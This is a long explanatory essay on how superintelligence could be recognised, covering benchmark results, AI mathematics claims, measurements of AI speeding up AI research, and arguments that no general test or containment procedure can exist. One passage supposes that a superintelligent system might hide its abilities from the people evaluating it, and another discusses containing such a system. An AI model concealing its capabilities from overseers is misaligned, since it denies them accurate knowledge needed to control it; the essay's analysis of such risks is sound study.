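### A test based on randomness

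Most intelligence tests for AI compare it with people, but *SuperARC* (Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, 2026) compares it with a mathematical ideal. Its senior author, Hector Zenil of King's College London, explained this ideal in Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), where he defined a superintelligence as a system that is "flawless" at picking out the key features of data and then predicting whatever can be predicted. This definition is stricter than Bostrom's because it requires perfection, which no human achieves, but much narrower because it covers only two abilities.

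The ideal comes from algorithmic information theory, which measures the complexity of a sequence by the length of the shortest program that produces it. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 are simple, because a one-line program can print them all. The digits of π look random, but a short program produces them too. A truly random sequence has no description much shorter than itself. Someone who finds the short program can also predict the next digit by letting the program continue. Zenil thinks science works the same way, by replacing long lists of observations with a compact theory.

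No program can find the shortest description of every sequence, so Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues estimate complexity. They run a huge number of tiny programs and count how often each output appears. Simple sequences appear more often:

complexity ≈ −log₂(frequency)

If 1 in 1,024 programs produces a sequence, its complexity is about 10 bits. This method works only for short sequences, so longer ones are cut into blocks and the results are added up. Repeating a block adds few bits. For example, a 10-bit block that appears eight times counts as 10 + log₂ 8 = 13 bits, not 80.

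In the main test, language models had to give a formula that reproduced each of 100 short sequences of 0s and 1s. A correct answer could be a real formula, a list of the positions of the 1s, or just a copy of the sequence. The score rewards real formulas most:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ ÷ 10 + w₃p₃ ÷ 100

Here p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the shares of answers that were formulas, lists and copies, and each w is a weight between 0 and 1 that rises as the answers get simpler relative to the sequences. Claude 3.5 gave formulas for 6% of the sequences and lists for 14%, with weights of 0.449 and 0.428, so it scored 0.449 × 0.06 + 0.428 × 0.14 ÷ 10 = 0.033.

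| System | Answers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers' own method | Correct formulas every time | 1.000 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | Lists of positions every time | 0.042 |
| Claude 3.5 | 6% formulas, 14% lists, 80% wrong | 0.033 |
| ChatGPT-4o Mini | Copies every time | 0.008 |
| ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude 4.5 | Wrong every time | 0.000 |

Other tasks gave similar results. When models wrote code to produce a sequence, most of the correct programs simply printed it. Three AI forecasting systems also had to predict the last digit of sequences that followed a hidden rule. The best was right 70% of the time, and the other two did little better than guessing.

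Zenil concluded that companies are training newer models to do well on human-centred tests, at the expense of deeper abilities. But any of these models could have scored above zero by repeating the question, so a zero may show that a model attempted a real formula and got it wrong, while ChatGPT-4o Mini scored more without attempting one. ChatGPT-4.5's first place among the language models is also doubtful. Its weight of 0.419 suggests that its lists were about twice as complex, on the researchers' own scale, as the sequences they described. It came first because a list earns ten times the credit of a copy, not because it had compressed anything.

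The perfect score in the first row should be read with even more caution. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues write that their method would excel "by design", because the same technique measures complexity and generates the answers. The method can't hold a conversation or plan a journey, so if it passes a test for superintelligence, that result is a false positive.

The researchers acknowledge that a system could do very well on their test and still lack social intelligence, common sense or goal-directed behaviour, and that their complexity estimates depend on how long the blocks are. Language models did much better on sequences of ordinary whole numbers, but the researchers excluded those from the main score because they suspected that the models had memorised them. That suspicion may be right, although mathematicians also often begin by recognising a familiar sequence.

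Taken literally, the definition also excludes every possible machine, because no program can always find the shortest description. A real system could only come close, and someone would have to decide how close is enough.

The test has prominent supporters. In King's College London's *New study introduces a test for artificial superintelligence* (2025), the psychologist Gary Marcus said the results fit his long-standing view that language models are not moving towards real intelligence. According to the same press release, Zenil founded a company that applies "Superintelligence" to healthcare, so he has a commercial interest in the alternative he recommends. By June 2026 he was less dismissive of language models. He told Nautilus that the people who expected general intelligence to come from pattern matching and more data were "more right" than he had believed, and that some AI systems had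 recently found very creative proofs for old mathematical problems. He attributed much of this to the logical tools that engineers now connect to the models.

### How quickly models overtake hard tests

Tests that seemed very difficult for AI have stayed difficult for only months. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports that the best score by a leading AI model was 0.5% when it released the puzzles in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September.

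On the same day, Astra also scored 99.9% with different surrounding software, which used OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's context. The foundation considers the lower score the fair one to compare with other models' scores. The choice of software made a difference of 37 percentage points here, so a score reflects both the model and its software. The foundation also said it wasn't claiming that Astra was AGI. Since people can solve every puzzle, even a perfect score would only show that an AI had matched them at this kind of task.

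FrontierMath Tier 4 has the opposite problem. Its research-level mathematics questions are too hard for nearly everyone, so a high score does suggest superhuman breadth in mathematics. The best model answered about 5% of them in July 2025. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the test, declared the tier saturated, meaning its scores no longer distinguish the best models from one another.

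A test can't show how far a system's ability exceeds what the test requires. Two systems that answer all 43 questions correctly get the same score, even if one struggled and the other could do far more. Questions with known answers also can't show that a system goes beyond what experts know, since at least one expert had to solve each question to write the marking scheme. The marking schemes can also be wrong, and Epoch had corrected errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems before Astra took the test.

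### The Einstein Test

Making a great discovery would be a much harder test, but nobody can write a marking scheme for a discovery that no one has made. In *The Einstein Test*, Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld (2025) propose using past discoveries instead. They would give an AI only what people knew before a great insight and see whether it reaches the same insight. They exclude lucky finds such as penicillin and prefer physics and mathematics because experts can check whether two theories are formally equivalent. Their main example is special relativity, which Einstein published in 1905.

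The test has six steps:

1. The developers describe their AI and how they will train it, and a committee checks the plan for bias.
2. The committee reveals which insight it has chosen. The developers may not adapt the AI to it.
3. The committee supplies everything people knew before the insight and nothing from afterwards.
4. The developers train the AI on this material, and the committee checks that nobody nudges it towards the answer.
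5. The AI receives questions that were unsolved at the time.
6. A separate team answers its requests for experimental results, if scientists of the period could have done the experiment or the AI can invent the equipment.

The AI continues until it announces a solution or gives up. It must be allowed to give up, because telling it that an answer exists would be a hint. The team can also refuse an experiment that would cost far more than the original discovery did.

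Hints are very hard to avoid. Historians would have to find out what puzzled the original scientists before those scientists knew what they were looking for. Benrimoh and colleagues suggest challenging the AI to explain "time dilation", the slowing of moving clocks. But special relativity predicts this effect, so the question reveals that time can slow down, which was one of the hardest ideas to accept. A fairer question would describe only the puzzling experiments with light.

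A test's result could depend on how much its questions reveal. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) argues that language models are good at finding patterns and increasingly good at deduction, but can't make the leap to a new basic assumption. Yet according to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions but world models might*, he concedes that a model could probably derive general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, if given Einstein's assumptions. Zahavy also disputes the idea that creativity is a form of data compression, because Einstein had few observations to compress when he developed the theory. This is a serious objection to Zenil's account of science. Zahavy's own claim is also disputed. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) points out that an AI system called Co-Scientist has generated hypotheses, and that laboratories later confirmed selected predictions from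 them.

Passing the rediscovery test would show that a machine can match the best human insight in one field, which is not yet superintelligence. Benrimoh and colleagues claim only that a pass would strongly indicate the possibility of superintelligence. They think one rediscovery would be remarkable and five or ten would be extraordinary. They would then give successful systems all current knowledge and ask them to solve open problems.

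They also admit that a failure wouldn't rule out superintelligence. Current AI learns from enormous amounts of text, and much less of it existed in 1905. A system that failed after learning from the text available then might succeed with the text available now.

### Models trained on old texts

Several researchers have begun training the kind of model this test requires. For the Machina Mirabilis experiment, Michael Hla trained a model with 3.3 billion parameters on about 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900, then gave it evidence that contradicted the physics of the time. AI Productivity's *Can an LLM Trained Only on Pre-1900 Text Rediscover Modern Physics?* reports that the model sometimes reached a correct idea, but inconsistently and amid incoherent reasoning.

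Hla also used reinforcement learning to train a version of the model on these contradictions. The online description, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, lists the photoelectric effect, the radiation from hot objects and radioactive decay among the evidence. Physicists now know that these were the observations that mattered, so choosing them is the sort of help that Benrimoh and colleagues want to prevent. The model did poorly even with this help, but it was tiny by current standards, so the result is weak evidence about what a large model could do.

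Later knowledge also leaks easily into the training data, because old books can have modern introductions and libraries can record the wrong date. According to the description of *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard model's training data included some material from after 1900, so Hla trained this separate version without it. Telling a modern model to forget everything after 1900 is no substitute for training on older text, because such prompts don't reliably remove what the model has learned (*Time Machine Experiments*, 2026).

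Researchers can look for leaks by asking the model about events after its cutoff. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a test with 2,344 historical events, in which correct answers about later ones suggest that later text got into the training data. The training data can also cover less than the cutoff date implies. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) measured how poorly a model of classical Chinese predicted accounts of each year. Its predictions began to worsen before the official cutoff of 1840, partly because the court chronicles that dominate its training text for the period end in 1820. An AI with a 1905 cutoff might similarly have been trained on little text about the physics of 1904.

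A larger model called Talkie has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. *Introducing talkie*, its developers' announcement, cites a question from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, about whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Talkie can't answer this because its training data includes text published after the theory. The programmer Simon Willison also points out that its developers used modern models to help train the chat version, which could have given it later knowledge.

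The developers estimate that they could collect more than a trillion tokens of historical text, according to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*. They estimate this would be enough to train a model about as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT and is far weaker than current models. There may not be enough old text to train a strong candidate by today's methods, so the concession that failure proves little matters in practice.

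Two other approaches avoid the shortage. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues rewrite known discoveries as puzzles without the technical terms and give them to modern models, though a model might still recognise the discovery. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) suggests building artificial worlds with hidden laws that an AI has to discover. The AI can't have read about those laws, but the designers have to make them hard enough to be interesting. If AI succeeded in such worlds but never found comparable laws in ours, the reason might be that the remaining physics is too complex or too hard to test.

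### What a real discovery would have to show

A discovery avoids the problem of leaked answers if it really is new. To be evidence of superintelligence, it also has to be correct and difficult, and the AI has to have done most of the important work. AI companies' recent claims have had problems on all four points.

In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to SoylentNews, Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, replied that "open" there meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had done a useful literature search, finding existing papers that he had missed.

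A later claim about an Erdős problem was more convincing. In 2026 Liam Price, an amateur, used ChatGPT to solve Problem #1196, which was about 60 years old. Nautilus reports that the AI supplied the main logical breakthrough and that leading mathematicians verified it. The result therefore seems new and correct. The problem's age is weaker evidence that it was hard, because a problem can stay open for decades when few people work on it.

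OpenAI made its largest claim on October 6, 2026, when it released 722 manuscripts by an unnamed, unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. It withdrew three within a day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction in the two that depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 others, as reported in Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

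By late November, about 42% of the main results had a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Such a check rules out slips like the sign error, but it doesn't show that the formal statement captures the intended problem. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be right or fixable but thought some of the others would contain errors, possibly serious ones. If 42% of the 372 groups have been checked, about 216 have not. Even if 90% of those were right (an invented figure), about 22 would be wrong.

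Some of the manuscripts are also hard to read, which slows human checking. In *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who couldn't understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his area. He thought seven were relevant, and only one had a formal check.

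The results vary widely in difficulty. The release includes a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about how hard it is for computers to find even approximate solutions to some problems. It also includes a claim that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros whose real part is greater than 7/8, as International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports. The full Riemann hypothesis is that all the important zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2, and nobody had previously ruled out zeros in any strip of fixed width next to 1. Many of the world's best mathematicians have worked on these questions, so either result, if correct, would be very strong evidence of superhuman mathematical ability. The independent panel of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted has not endorsed the findings.

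Other results may be much easier than the word "open" suggests. Some of the questions were so specific that several mathematicians doubted anyone at OpenAI would have thought of them, and suggested that the model had posed them itself. A system that chooses its own questions can choose ones it can answer. OpenAI says it gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. If each group answers one problem, the success rate is about 9%. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve as well, which would show whether it solves hard problems fairly reliably or only occasionally across a very large number of attempts.

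Even the occasional successes are impressive, because no human mathematician has produced original work in so many areas so quickly. An average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time. Michael Douglas, a mathematician at Harvard, called the release the start of "a new era". Whether he is right depends on whether most of the important results survive checking.

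The human contribution to a proof is harder to establish than its correctness, because the finished proof doesn't show where the ideas came from. OpenAI didn't publish the prompts for the 722 manuscripts. A month earlier, it had claimed a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the model took about 88 hours to find the solution, followed by 17 hours of formalisation and checking. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denies. If the allegation is true, the proof could still be correct, but it would be much weaker evidence that the AI made the breakthrough.

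A similar dispute arose in biology after Reuters reported in September 2026 that, according to Anthropic, Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. According to the New York Times article *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a research group in Copenhagen then said it had already studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. One way to estimate Claude's contribution would be to give a fresh copy of the model the same information, except for the group's unpublished findings. If the copy reached the same conclusion, Claude wouldn't have needed the group's help.

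### The tasks of Marcus and Brundage

Mathematics and biology cover only a small part of what the usual definitions of superintelligence require. In December 2024, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, made a bet on a broader list of ten tasks. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027.

Many educated people could do five of the tasks. An AI has to follow a new film, including the jokes and plot twists, and answer questions about a new novel. It has to write accurate short biographies, learn almost any new video game within hours, and write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases. Two more technical tasks are to write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description and to turn any proof in the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check. The last three are to produce, with little or no human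 involvement, books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, screenplays worthy of an Oscar and scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize.

The 722 manuscripts are relevant to only two of these tasks, the discoveries and the conversion of proofs, and they match even those only loosely. Marcus and Brundage require an AI to convert arbitrary proofs by other people, but fewer than half of OpenAI's own main results have a formal version. The literary tasks also depend on judges' tastes, since no computer can check whether a novel deserves a prize.

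Doing eight of the ten tasks would not prove superintelligence. An AI could win the bet for Brundage without making a great discovery, and people have already done nearly everything on the list. Failure would be more informative, because a superintelligence should be able to follow the plot of a film. If an AI repeatedly couldn't, even a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture would show only that it was extraordinarily good at mathematics.

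## Would an AI that improves itself be a stronger sign?

An AI that improved itself would be a stronger sign than one whose subsystems coordinate without instruction, but it would mainly be a sign that superintelligence was on its way. Recursive self-improvement means AI building better AI, which then builds better AI. A machine that was good at AI research and little else could use this process to become good at everything. AI systems already help with AI research, so the strength of the evidence depends on how much they contribute and how much of the work still needs people.

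### Good's argument

Good's 1966 argument about the ultraintelligent machine has four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine would far outdo any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. Those machines could do the same, so an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

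Step 1 is a definition, so there is nothing to dispute. Step 2 is true of design, but someone also has to make chips, supply electricity and run experiments, and intelligence alone can't shorten a six-week experiment to a day. Step 3 has a gap, because a machine that designs better than any person will produce something better than people could, but not necessarily something better than itself. It might already be close to the best that existing hardware allows. Step 4 assumes the most, because each generation has to find large enough improvements after earlier generations have used up the easy ones. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports that critics such as François Chollet expect fundamental constraints or diminishing returns to prevent an explosion.

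In Good's argument, superintelligence comes first and self-improvement follows. Field and colleagues describe a version that starts earlier, with an AI that can do the work of today's AI researchers. If an AI at that level can start improving itself, seeing it do so wouldn't show that it was superintelligent.

### How strong the loop has to be

Suppose engineers improve an AI by 1%, and the better AI then helps them find a further 0.5%. That gain leads to another 0.25%, and so on. The total improvement levels off at 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... = 2%. If each 1% gain instead leads to a further gain of more than 1%, growth continues until something else limits it, such as a shortage of chips.

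More generally, let r be the size of each gain relative to the one before. If r is less than 1, then

total gain = first gain ÷ (1 − r)

The table shows what follows from a first gain of 1%, with every gain measured as a percentage of the AI's original ability.

| r | Total after 10 gains | Total after 50 gains | Eventual total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2% |
| 0.9 | 6.5% | 9.9% | 10% |
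| 1 | 10% | 50% | No limit |
| 1.1 | 15.9% | 1,164% | No limit |

In practice, people keep working on the AI too. Suppose researchers contribute 1 point of improvement every month, and AI adds r times the previous month's total gain. With r = 0.5, the monthly gains are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, and they approach 2, so AI doubles the pace of progress without causing an explosion. With r = 1.1, the gains are 1, 2.1, 3.3 and 4.6, and they keep growing. A company that found its pace had doubled could be in either situation, so it would have to keep measuring.

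The model is very simple. In practice, r could fall as good ideas become harder to find, or rise as AI takes over more of the work. The length of each round also matters. If each round took five years, progress would look slow for decades even with r = 1.1.

### What would change researchers' minds

Field and colleagues asked AI researchers what evidence would change their view of automated AI research. They invited 182 people and, in August and September 2025, interviewed the 25 who agreed. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits. Milestones or evidence came up in 22 of the interviews.

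Coding ability was the most common answer, given in eight interviews. A professor suggested 10,000 lines of entirely correct code, because an AI capable of that could rewrite most of PyTorch, the software many researchers use to build neural networks. Others watched the length of tasks AI can finish alone, and one was waiting for AI to complete tasks that take a person 40 hours.

In five interviews, people mentioned "existence proofs", single demonstrations that don't have to be reliable, such as an AI training a model with 7 billion parameters almost entirely by itself. People mentioned productivity growth in three interviews, and the boost that AI gives researchers in three. One person suggested a factor of ten for that boost. Two people would take notice if companies began keeping their best models for internal use.

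Some participants wanted evidence of originality or judgement. A PhD student suggested that an AI might invent a new way of training models and show that it works on a model with about 30 billion parameters. A researcher at a large technology company wanted to see models get better at judging research ideas in fields they hadn't trained on. Fifteen participants distinguished having good ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having them to be harder for AI.

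By late 2026, AI had come close to several of these milestones. The Bun rewrite was more than 50 times as long as the professor's 10,000 lines, although Sumner supervised it closely and the copies made mistakes. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement) that Anthropic also had three internal models better than any the public had seen. Anyone who named these milestones in 2025 should now take automated AI research more seriously, although none of the milestones requires a superintelligence.

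The counts show which ideas came up in the interviews, not how common they are in the field. Ten of the 25 participants were recruited through recommendations or professional contacts, and people who agree to an interview on this subject may find it more plausible than those who ignore the invitation. A single researcher devised the categories. Only two participants clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement, but 16 interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. In the model above, most participants accepted that r could be above zero, and many doubted that it would stay above 1.

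### How much AI contributes now

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and people still supervised this work. The share also doesn't show how much faster the research went, since Claude might have led the easiest quarter of the work.

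OpenAI measures how often its agents complete research tasks by themselves. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one.

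The most detailed outside study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

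Much of the public evidence came from an index in which Anthropic combines its models' scores on many tests. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's finding that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain this. It also considered a hiring spree, new data and a research breakthrough. Rodriguez explains that any of these might have started the acceleration, but they couldn't explain how long it had lasted.

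*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance causes about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has risen from 1 to 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase, and without it the pace would be about 1.2. In the monthly model, a steady pace of 2 would then imply r = 0.4, because 1.2 ÷ (1 − 0.4) = 2. A loop that weak would never run away. But METR also saw evidence that some growth rates had recently risen further, and if the pace is still rising, r could be much higher.

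The estimate of 2 is uncertain. Lorica points out that the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. One possible reason, which METR acknowledges, is that Anthropic's progress was unusually slow from 2023 to 2025, which would make its recent pace look faster. The index also favours tasks whose answers are easy to check.

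Outsiders can't fully check the reasoning either, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said revealing what drives the acceleration would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. That is a fair reason to withhold the evidence, but the public still has to rely heavily on METR's judgement.

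Employees gave much higher figures for their own work. Those using Anthropic's most capable internal model thought they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The figure comes from interviews and informal Slack polls. METR (2026) had criticised a previous Anthropic staff survey in May for its small sample and its framing, and because Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR's earlier research also suggests that people find it hard to judge how much AI helps them.

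Even if the employees are right about their twelvefold gain, research may speed up by less. Suppose half a project's time is human work and the other half is waiting for experiments to run. If the human work becomes 12 times as fast, the project takes 0.5 ÷ 12 + 0.5 = 0.54 of the original time, so it finishes about 1.8 times as fast.

Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), who works at METR, calculates from this increase that coding agents alone must have more than doubled an Anthropic researcher's effective output. He assumes that each line of code is as useful as before, and notes that some of his colleagues disagree with his approach.

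### Do the estimates conflict?

The sources differ partly because they describe different periods. Anthropic said earlier in 2026 that the gains it could identify in Claude Mythos Preview came from human research, and that the AI models of the time had given no significant help (quoted in Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*). METR similarly thinks causes other than AI played a large role in the acceleration in late 2025. AI could still account for most of the acceleration by October 2026, because much better models were available by then.

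Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at roughly double the previous pace of progress. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the threshold is met if the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. According to Zvi, Anthropic estimated in its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 that progress was at least 1.5 times as fast as before, which leaves open whether it had doubled.

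The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, gives Anthropic's view that this model does not meet the threshold, though the company calls the assessment uncertain. The next day, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. These statements concern different things, and Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both can be true.

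Dates don't explain every disagreement. Anthropic concluded in its August risk report that its models hadn't reached the threshold. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), considered it plausible that models from mid-July already had. Both organisations were judging the same models and had access to much of the same data.

The choice of tasks matters too. The technologist Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that workplace data from OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks than popular forecasts suggest. He also finds that the length of task OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than those forecasts predicted. METR's doubling applies to well-specified tasks, so it could hold on tests even if Naam is right about messy work. His data also come from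 different companies. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update on publicly available models, that measurement may get harder still.

People also use "recursive self-improvement" to mean different things. OpenAI defines it as the process by which AI speeds up the development of future AI, which is already happening. The Indian Express reserves it for an AI that designs and develops its successor without human intervention, which nobody has demonstrated. Anthropic told METR that the acceleration came mainly from AI assisting people, with some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

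### Haven't tools always built better tools?

If self-improvement only means that AI helps to build AI, it may be nothing new. Blacksmiths used hammers to make better hammers, and programmers use compilers to build better compilers. One researcher in the interview study objected to banning self-improvement partly because even compiler optimisation could count as self-improvement.

The usual reply is that it depends on how much of the loop runs without people. Suppose improving an AI takes ten steps of one week each. If AI cuts nine of them to almost no time, the cycle takes about one week instead of ten, but people still set the pace. Automating the tenth step removes that limit, and the next cycle might take an hour. One academic whom Field and colleagues interviewed expected companies to try to remove people from the loop for this reason.

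The steps that remain also need to be the important ones. For decades, programs have been able to test thousands of neural network settings unattended overnight and keep the best, but a person still decided what to search for and whether the result was worth having. An AI that chose the research questions, ran the experiments, judged the results and trained its successor would be doing something no hammer or compiler does. The line still wouldn't be perfectly sharp, because people could hand over those decisions gradually.

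### Near is different from here

Cotra argues that if the present acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. This forecast assumes that superintelligence hasn't arrived yet. Whether the acceleration will compound is the hardest part to establish. METR found no significant bottlenecks that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident in this assessment because it had changed its view several times as it learned more.

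A doubling of pace is poor evidence that a superintelligence already exists, since good researchers with capable assistants could also produce it. If a company were using a machine that far exceeded its best scientists for research, we would expect a much larger effect. The current figures are therefore mild evidence against a superintelligence at work inside Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November that AI could not yet build its own successor but might be able to soon, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

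Fully automated AI research would be much stronger evidence, but it could still be a false positive. AI research suits machines unusually well because much of it is programming and a computer can score many of the results. An AI could be the best in the world at it and still be mediocre at law or diplomacy. One participant in the interview study therefore suggested watching whether models' abilities become more even across fields. A model that was good at everything could improve itself in every way it needed to, while an uneven one might be held back by its weaknesses.

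Looking for self-improvement could also produce false negatives, because a superintelligence's owners might never allow it to work on its own design. Anthropic has already adopted a mild restriction of this kind. Tech Trenches reports that the company will wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it to make future models more capable. The Tech Trenches author is sceptical because nobody outside the company can check whether it keeps to the rule.

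As with coordination, the main evidence of superintelligence would be how well the resulting AI performed, in this case outside AI research. Its history of self-improvement would help explain how it reached that level.

### RAND's indicators

The research organisation RAND considers how much AI speeds up AI research the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains in capability. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, recommend following several indicators at once. Language models wrote most of the paper's first draft, and the human researchers directed, checked and revised it. The table lists five of the paper's indicators alongside recent evidence.

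| Indicator | Recent evidence |
|---|---|
| AI completes software projects of several weeks by itself | Fable 5.2's subagents built a prototype operating system in eight days, according to Anthropic |
| AI substantially automates more than 50% of AI research | Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its own research in August |
| AI completes longer tasks alone | OpenAI's agents completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour research tasks in October |
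| AI scores higher on private tests | Anthropic's index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 |
| Researchers report more help from AI | Anthropic staff reported a twelvefold gain in productivity |

Sarma and colleagues propose the top two as triggers for reassessment. If AI reaches either, they think planners should revise any assumption that AGI is a long way off. This is more cautious than requiring a fixed response as soon as a measurement crosses a threshold. They also give more weight to agreement between several imperfect signals than to any single measure.

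A forecaster in the interview study warned that the more concrete a line is, the less closely it tracks the abstract danger people worry about. The 50% trigger already has this problem, because Anthropic counts research that Claude "leads" while RAND refers to research that AI "substantially" automates. A company could cross the line in either direction by changing what it counts, even if its AI stayed the same.

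## Could a superintelligence be recognised by people less capable than it?

People could recognise a superintelligence in fields where answers are easy to check, even if they could never have found those answers on their own. They would struggle in fields where nobody can check the answers, and they might fail completely if the system hid its abilities. Some computer scientists have argued that, for mathematical reasons, no general test for superintelligence can exist.

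### The undecidability argument

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, argue that no general procedure can decide whether a program is superintelligent. The paper is mainly about whether people could stop a superintelligent machine from doing harm, but the Max Planck Society's announcement of it, *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, also highlights the conclusion that people might not know when one had arrived.

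The argument builds on the halting problem, which is the problem of predicting whether a given program will finish or run for ever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no checker can do this correctly for every program. If one could, someone could write a program that runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of what it predicts. The program would stop if the checker predicted that it would run for ever, and run for ever if the checker predicted that it would stop, so the checker would be wrong either way.

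Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951, extends this result to every property that depends only on a program's behaviour and that some programs have and others lack. No procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether the program has such a property.

To see how this might apply to superintelligence, suppose a programmer has a perfect superintelligence checker and a superintelligent program called Sage. She wants to know whether another program, P, ever finishes, so she writes a third program that runs P and then Sage. The third program will act like a superintelligence if P finishes, but otherwise it will never get as far as Sage. She could therefore find out whether P finishes by running the checker on the third program. Since no program can work this out in every case, the perfect checker can't exist. In an earlier preprint, Alfonseca and colleagues (2016)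 use much the same construction, with a step that harms people in place of Sage, to show that no procedure can always predict harm.

It is disputed whether Rice's theorem covers superintelligence. The theorem applies only to properties that programs with the same answers always share. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, conjectures that superintelligence isn't such a property, because it depends on speed as well as on giving the right answers. A machine that outperforms people at every intellectual activity must beat them at bullet chess, in which players have only a minute or two for the whole game. If P takes a billion years to finish, the third program will eventually give the same answers as Sage, but nobody would call it superintelligent. Fox doesn't claim that a general checker is possible, only that this theorem may not rule one out.

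### Arbitrary programs and particular ones

Even if the theorem applies, it is not specific to intelligence. It also rules out a procedure that decides, for every possible program, whether the program squares numbers correctly. People can still know that their own calculators work, because that only requires checking one particular program.

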